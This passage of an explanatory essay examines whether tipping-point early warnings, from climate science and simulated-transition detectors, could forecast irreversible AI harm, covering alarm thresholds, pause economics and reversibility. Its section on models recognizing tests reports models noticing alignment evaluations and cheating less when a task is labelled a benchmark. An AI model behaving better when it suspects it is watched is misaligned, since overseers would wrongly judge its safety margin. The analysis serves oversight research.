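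Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, raised three objections. The method assumes a type of threshold and a steady approach to it. Temperature in one region may not represent the circulation. Early measurements are sparse, so the way researchers fill the gaps can change the variance and autocorrelation. When Ben-Yami's team applied the method to other temperature data sets and other proxies for the circulation, the estimated tipping date ranged from 2050 to 8065.

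Small differences in the data can produce such an enormous range because the forecast date is when a straight line through the squares of the recovery rate reaches zero. If the square falls from 1 to 0.5 over a century, the line reaches zero after another 100 years. If the square falls only to 0.9, the line takes another 900 years, and if it falls only to 0.98, another 4,900. The stated range of 2025 to 2095 covers the uncertainty within one model and one set of measurements, but not the uncertainty about whether they are the right ones.

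The dispute is about the date, and its outcome would not show that the circulation is safe. Ashwin and colleagues strengthen the objections by stressing that even a very good fit over a long period doesn't guarantee that a trend will continue to a tipping point. In their September 2026 paper, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen still regard fitting a full model as promising, because it may detect weakening that simple statistics miss. They also show that a stable component in the measurements makes a system look farther from its threshold than it is, so if the estimate contains this error, the true date is earlier than estimated. Current evidence supports concern about the circulation much better than it supports predicting a collapse in any particular decade.

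### Detectors trained on simulated transitions

If simple statistics discard useful information, a neural network trained on whole records might do better. Real transitions are too rare to provide enough training data, so researchers simulate them. The results can be good when the network is trained to detect a distinctive pattern. In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) trained networks to recognize flickering, in which random disturbances push a system back and forth between two stable states before it settles in the new one. They used 4,000 simulated records, half with flickering and half without.

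They then tested the networks on six unfamiliar simulated systems, including deliberately difficult cases in which the disturbances grew stronger for a while but the system stayed in one state. Variance rises in these cases as well as when a system flickers between states, so it usually did no better than guessing. The networks clearly outperformed it on all six systems. On real data, the networks detected flickering in three of five records, two of them body temperatures of dormice entering hibernation and one a record of ancient climate in Ethiopia. They missed it in two other dormice, possibly because the temperature spikes were spaced differently from those in the training data. All five records came from systems that changed state, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. The networks would also miss systems that tip without flickering.

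Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues trained a more general predictor, TipPFN, on about a million tasks drawn from simulated systems (*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, May 2026). Each system contained one of three standard bifurcations, surrounded by a random network of other variables. TipPFN estimates how much of the distance to the threshold remains. It can work from one record alone or also use other records from the same system, some of which may show a transition.

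The table gives its AUC in several tests, averaged over different amounts of advance notice. The safe examples included systems that moved towards a threshold without reaching it, which made the task harder than telling collapsing systems from stable ones. The researchers reported each method's scores using the settings that did best across these same tests, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

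| Test | TipPFN, no other records | TipPFN, two other records | Rising variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated folds | 0.876 | 0.955 | 0.633 |
| Simulated Atlantic circulation, tipped by rapid change | 0.257 | 0.913 | 0.270 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.674 | 0.816 | 0.515 |
| Extinction of water fleas | 0.527 | 0.833 | 0.540 |
| Noisy laboratory system that starts to oscillate | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
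| Average of all 15 tests | 0.678 | 0.859 | 0.572 |

An average of 0.859 is a large improvement on rising variance, and it shows that much of the older signals' weakness comes from the statistics, not the data. But the gain depends heavily on the extra records. Without them, TipPFN scored 0.257 on the Atlantic model, usually ranking runs that would tip as safer than runs that wouldn't. More records don't always help, either. TipPFN's score for seizures fell from 0.674 to 0.361 with one extra record, then rose to 0.816 with two, and in the laboratory system it never did noticeably better than guessing.

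Sevinchan and colleagues also applied TipPFN to six real records without drawing on other records. It detected instability in a power grid two minutes before the failure became apparent, and its estimate of when a cyanobacteria population would collapse was off by about a week. These results are encouraging, but both records come from systems already known to have failed, so they are open to Boettiger and Hastings's objection. A method with an excellent hit rate can still raise many false alarms, as O'Brien and colleagues found with EWSNet in the test on nine lakes.

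Training on simulations has a more basic limit, because TipPFN approximates a Bayesian answer whose prior is the collection of systems the researchers chose to simulate. The operator who left the Step theory off the list became more and more confident that the dial was safe, and a predictor could be just as confidently wrong about a kind of transition that its training did not prepare it for. TipPFN can sometimes generalize beyond its prior, since it succeeded with rapid change, which did not cause tipping in any training example. But it did so most reliably with other records from the same system, and a system that has never tipped has no record of its own transition. A simulation can replace that record, as one did successfully for the water fleas, if someone understands the system well enough to build it.

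## What an early warning of irreversible AI harm would require

No society is known to have crossed an irreversible threshold because of AI, and people would want a warning before the first case. That warning would therefore have to rely on theory about how systems behave near a threshold, so the system being monitored must meet the theory's conditions.

Ashwin and colleagues give four requirements for a skilful forecast of a bifurcation. Outside conditions must change slowly compared with the system's recovery. Random disturbances must be weak enough not to hide the system's own behaviour. Observers must be able to estimate the system's stability with a known error, and they must know how far ahead they can extend the trend. These requirements assume that the system has a stable state to return to and that a measurable variable reflects that state. Forecasting for AI also requires that the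 system not change its behaviour because someone is watching it, which lake researchers can ignore.

### How long a record has to be

For a system that recovers at a steady rate k from independent random pushes, a record of length T covers kT recovery times. The relative error in the estimated recovery rate is then about

√(2 / (kT)).

A record lasting 50 recovery times gives an error of about 20 percent, and one lasting 200 gives about 10 percent. Measuring more often hardly helps once the measurements are much closer together than the recovery time. The table shows how long 200 recovery times would be for three kinds of system, using invented but plausible recovery times.

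| System | Recovery time | Record needed for a 10 percent error |
|---|---|---|
| Group of AI agents | 10 minutes | 33 hours |
| Training run | 100 steps | 20,000 steps |
| Institution, such as a hospital | 3 months | 50 years |

Conditions also have to stay roughly constant while the record accumulates, and in an institution they don't. Anthropic alone produced four Mythos models between April and November 2026, so a record of even five years would mix reactions to many different systems. An institution can still measure its recovery directly, without statistics on natural fluctuations. A hospital could switch off its AI tools for a day each year and time how long the staff take to restore normal service. If the time rose from two hours to five and then to twelve, the hospital would know that its dependence was becoming harder to reverse.

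A training run produces plenty of data, but it has no resting state because training is meant to keep changing the model. A finished model's weights are fixed, so it has nothing to recover from between conversations. Its successor is a different system rather than the same system a little closer to a threshold.

Groups of agents best fit the requirements for an early warning. In the conformity model of De Marzo and colleagues, if every agent answers once per round, the group tips when the share of a small disturbance that remains from one round to the next reaches 1. The table gives this share for the earlier example with β = 2, in which the old majority collapsed once the opposing leaning h reached 0.27.

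| Leaning h | Share of the disturbance left after one round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 47% |
| 0.26 | 82% |

An experimenter could plant a few dissenting agents for one round, remove them and measure how fast the majority recovers. Because software is easy to copy, the experimenter could restart the same group thousands of times, including under conditions where it never tips. This would provide more comparison cases than lake researchers usually have.

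This would work less well for agents with a shared record, because the record preserves the disturbance after the dissenters have gone. It probably would not have warned of the attack on Hugging Face either, because hundreds of agents joined after one found a weakness, which is closer to a sudden shock than to a gradual loss of stability.

Finding the right variable to measure is harder than collecting the data. Opinions in a group are easy to count, but nobody knows which measurement would show that a company was losing control of its AI agents or that a government was losing the ability to regulate them. As with the predator and its prey, the warning may appear only in a variable that nobody is tracking.

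### Models that recognize a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In 96 percent of cases in one of the tests AISI described in December 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports this figure.

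A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that this awareness affected their behavior, and cheema (2026) discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A judge found that the model's internal states connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether these choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

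Other evidence suggests that the effect can go in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single task.

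*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared safety tests with similar situations in real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The two results are compatible because peralice's added sentence revealed roughly what the test measured.

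A constant error would barely affect a warning based on a trend, but this error may grow as models improve. Suppose three successive models recognize a test 10, 50 and 90 percent of the time. Each cheats 5 percent of the time when it recognizes a test and 30 percent of the time otherwise, including in real use. The measured rate then falls from 27.5 to 17.5 to 7.5 percent although real behaviour has not changed. If the third model's rate in real use had doubled to 60 percent, the tests would still show only 10.5 percent, down from 17.5 percent for the second model, and a company relying on this trend would wrongly conclude that its safety margin had grown.

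Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen do, is the most direct way to detect the problem. This works for common behaviour, but catastrophic behaviour should be so rare in real use that there is almost nothing to compare.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Training runs lack a resting state, but some researchers have tried to forecast sudden changes in them by other means. Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning*, derived mathematical warning indicators for four kinds of transition. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, objects that they did not report how early the indicators give warning or how often they raise false alarms. Howe also says that no one had previously fixed a forecasting rule before testing it on new runs.

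Howe forecast when small transformers would learn induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the last time. He trained 30 that differed only in their random starting point, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run, a simpler component, an attention head that attends to the preceding token, had formed 825 to 1,125 steps earlier. Howe's rule forecasts induction within that same range of steps after the head passes a set strength. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it typically gave only 50 steps' notice.

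Howe then published the rule and tested it on unseen runs. The forecast was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. In later experiments, however, halving the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, more than doubled the gap between the head and the ability. Howe therefore switched to a proportional rule, in which induction appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the warning. This rule was right in all 5 runs at a previously untested learning rate.

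To count false alarms, Howe also trained models that were blocked from learning induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. At first the head gave no false alarms, but in a language where looking at the preceding token is useful in itself, it gave a false alarm in all 10 blocked runs. When the signal also required an early improvement in behaviour at the same time as the head, it gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs.

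So at least one forecast of a transition in training has passed a fair test on unseen runs, but the samples are small. At 95 percent confidence, five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 percent, and 33 runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 9 percent. Howe studied one ability with a known precursor, and most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor. A frontier developer also has only one run of each model and no blocked copies to compare it with.

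Another obstacle is that AI companies change their training methods with almost every generation of models. In earlier experiments on grokking, Howe found that the alarm tuned most carefully to avoid false alarms gave no warning once the training method changed.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an alarm for an irreversible threshold is right far more often than most of the methods tested on lakes, and goes off in 80 percent of the quarters that precede a crossing and 10 percent of the others. If 1 percent of quarters precede a crossing, then over 1,000 quarters the alarm goes off in 8 of the 10 that precede a crossing and in 99 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 107 alarms, or about 7.5 percent, are true.

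The alarm is still informative. The chance of a crossing is 7.5 percent after an alarm and 0.2 percent after a quarter with no alarm, compared with 1 percent beforehand. But for half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.8 percent without loss of sensitivity. Showing that an alarm is this reliable would take about 370 quarters in a row without a crossing or a false alarm, which is 92 years for one company.

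Whether a 7.5 percent chance justifies a pause depends on what is at stake. If a pause reliably prevents the crossing, it is worth its cost whenever

chance of crossing × loss from crossing > cost of a pause.

If an alarm has a 7.5 percent chance of being correct, pausing is worthwhile when the loss it would prevent is more than about 13 times the loss from pausing. An operator can then reasonably pause after every alarm while expecting more than nine in ten of them to be false. Staff and customers may disagree after several false alarms, so the operator would do well to announce the expected false alarm rate beforehand.

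### Where to set the alarm

An operator can usually make an alarm more sensitive by accepting more false alarms. The next table assumes that the warning signal follows a bell curve in ordinary quarters and, before a crossing, a bell curve of the same width centered on a higher value. The distance between the curves is chosen so that one alarm setting gives the 80 and 10 percent above. The last three columns show the total cost over 100 quarters, one of which precedes a crossing, in multiples of the cost of one pause.

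| False alarms | Crossings caught | Total cost if a crossing costs 20 | If it costs 100 | If it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (never pause) | 0% | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 42% | 13 | 59 | 582 |
| 10% | 80% | 15 | 31 | 211 |
| 30% | 95% | 32 | 36 | 86 |
| 50% | 98% | 51 | 52 | 67 |
| 100% (always pause) | 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The false alarm rate of the best setting shown rises from 1 percent to 50 percent as the loss grows from the equivalent of 20 pauses to 1,000. At 1,000, the operator should pause in about half of all quarters, and the total loss with the alarm is only a third lower than with a permanent pause.

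Ashwin and colleagues choose the setting closest to a perfect detector. This choice gives the two error rates equal weight, which is a sensible convention for comparing methods. Here it would give a false alarm rate of about 14 percent and catch 86 percent of crossings. If a crossing counts as a loss of 1,000, the resulting loss is 159, more than twice that of the best setting in the table. If a crossing counts as a loss of 20, the same setting raises the alarm too often.

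Calculating whether a warning justifies a pause requires an estimate of the loss from crossing the tipping point, and people who disagree about the danger of AI may give estimates that differ by a factor of thousands. Improving the warning signal will not settle that disagreement. The calculation depends just as much on how well pausing works. If a pause prevents only one crossing in ten, a loss of 1,000 justifies no more pausing than a loss of 100 would if pauses always worked.

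### When to stop without a signal

A safe step is found by dividing the margin by the steepness, so an operator who knows neither and has no usable alarm can't calculate one. Economists have studied this problem for resources with an unknown threshold. In *Uncertainty and irreversibility in groundwater resource management*, Tsur and Zemel (1995) considered a water reserve that suffers irreversible damage if pumping lowers it past an unknown level. They found a range of water levels at which the best policy is to hold the level where it is.

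The earlier example of a threshold equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 on a dial shows why. Suppose each extra unit on the dial is worth 4, and crossing the threshold causes an immediate loss of 20. If the dial has reached x without crossing the threshold, the hazard rate is 1/(10 − x), so the expected loss from going further is 20/(10 − x) per unit. This rises from 2 at x = 0 to 4 at x = 5, where it equals the gain, so an operator who starts at zero should stop at 5.

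Now suppose an operator has already turned the dial to 7 without harm. Going further adds 6.7 of expected harm per unit for a gain of 4. Going back gives up 4 per unit and makes nothing safer, since every setting up to 7 has turned out to be below the threshold. The operator should therefore stay at 7. Two operators who started with the same beliefs about the threshold can be right to stop at different settings, because one has already taken a risk without harm that the other should refuse.

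People may still have choices after crossing a threshold. Lemoine and Traeger allow for policy after the climate has tipped, so a higher temperature matters both because it raises the chance of tipping and because it leaves a worse world to manage afterwards. In their simulations, the possibility of tipping lowers the optimal peak warming by up to half a degree. Similarly, wider use of a doubtful AI system could leave more harm to manage if it fails, which is a reason to limit its use even when doing so doesn't change the chance of failure.

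### Waiting for harm that comes late

The operator at 7 can relax only because the loss in the example is immediate. Liski and Salanié warn that if harm is delayed, past steps may already have started a catastrophe. For example, a hidden flaw in widely used software might be there for months before anyone exploits it.

Waiting then provides information, but how much depends on the delay. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants frontier developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic has committed to 14 days as an experiment. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that introducing a model has crossed a threshold and that, if it has, the harm has the same chance of appearing each day until it does. The table gives the chance that the threshold has been crossed if no harm appears during the wait.

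| Average delay before harm appears | After 14 quiet days | After 90 quiet days |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.5% | Almost zero |
| One month | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| One year | 9.7% | 8.0% |

A 14-day observation period is a useful test for harms that appear within a week but almost useless for those that take a year. For the slower harms, the chance that one is still coming would fall to 1 percent only after about 29 months with no sign of it. A developer who took a new step every two months would have taken another 14 by then, with the effects of about six steps still pending at any time.

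Liski and Salanié find that it can be right to stop and then resume once enough time has passed without harm. In the example without a delay, the operator who stops at 5 learns nothing by waiting and so never has a reason to restart. Smaller steps are also more useful when harm is delayed, provided the developer waits between them.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to a company announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights. It took this precaution without any incident or credible suspicion of one.

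Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the 42-day delay to pretraining postpones the arrival of dangerous abilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the postponement. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and its results will be ready when pretraining starts.

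Waiting periods do better in his estimates, because they apply to every new model in turn.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, assumptions Lifland considers generous.

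Anthropic's stated aim for the delay was to improve security and alignment before training. Six weeks of that work may be worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous abilities by only the estimated two or three days. The estimate doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be, but it is evidence against treating the delay as extra time for society to prepare.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is necessary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Amodei wants to slow down, but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI promises great benefits. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States doesn't have a lead that long over China, so he wants an early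 pause followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement. He would consider a six-week delay far too short, whatever the company does with it. Amodei would consider it a substantial sacrifice, because competing American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Why an uncertain threshold weakens cooperation

A company that slows down alone bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the benefit. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem in laboratory games about climate change, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups of ten players could avoid a shared loss by contributing enough tokens. Some groups knew that the target was 150, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200.

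Groups that knew the target were almost certain to avoid the loss, but cooperation collapsed when the target was uncertain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference when the target was known.

The incentives explain most of this. Suppose a token costs €1 and failure costs each player €15. If the group is one token short of a known target, the player who contributes the last token avoids a €15 loss. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 tokens, one more token raises the chance of success by one percentage point, which is worth only 15 cents to the player who contributes it. The ten players together gain €1.50, so the group is better off if everyone contributes, but each player does better by holding back.

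Better information helps only if it narrows the range enough to make contributing pay. An extra token is worth €0.75 to its owner when the range is 20 tokens, which is less than it costs, but €1.50 when the range is 10, which is more. In a second experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found a dividing line of this kind in practice. Groups with a wide range nearly always crossed the threshold, while groups with a narrow one often avoided it.

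A moderately good early warning for AI might therefore improve every company's forecasts and still leave each with a reason to carry on. An agreement can avoid this problem by setting a limit that everyone can observe, such as a maximum number of operations or a minimum wait between models. The limit will not match the true threshold, but the parties would know exactly what they had promised, and an agreed penalty for breaking that promise could give them the missing incentive to stop.

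### Keeping the way back open

Smaller steps help when a measurable change occurs between them, and longer waits help when harm appears before the wait ends. The benefit of reversibility depends less on these conditions, because it reduces the loss from crossing a tipping point rather than the chance of crossing one.

Being able to undo a crossing also makes a mediocre alarm more useful. Suppose an operator can undo nine out of ten crossings with negligible loss, which reduces the average loss per crossing from the equivalent of 1,000 pauses to 100. The best setting shown in the table of alarm settings then changes from 50 percent false alarms to 10 percent, and the total loss falls from 67 to 31. With the same signal, the operator pauses about a fifth as often.

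For a developer, this means keeping old models ready to run and offering a new model through its own servers before releasing the weights, which nobody can recall. Permissions for agents can expire unless someone renews them. A hospital or a ministry can keep enough trained staff to work without the system, and test this with the kind of drill described above. Each of these measures costs money every year, even when nothing goes wrong, so competition will tend to make organizations cut them back.

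Reversal also takes time, and it may start too late if the harm is delayed. If a flaw takes a year to appear, a company that deletes its old model after six months will be unable to restore it when the flaw is discovered. The old arrangement has to remain available for at least as long as the harms it is meant to undo can take to appear.
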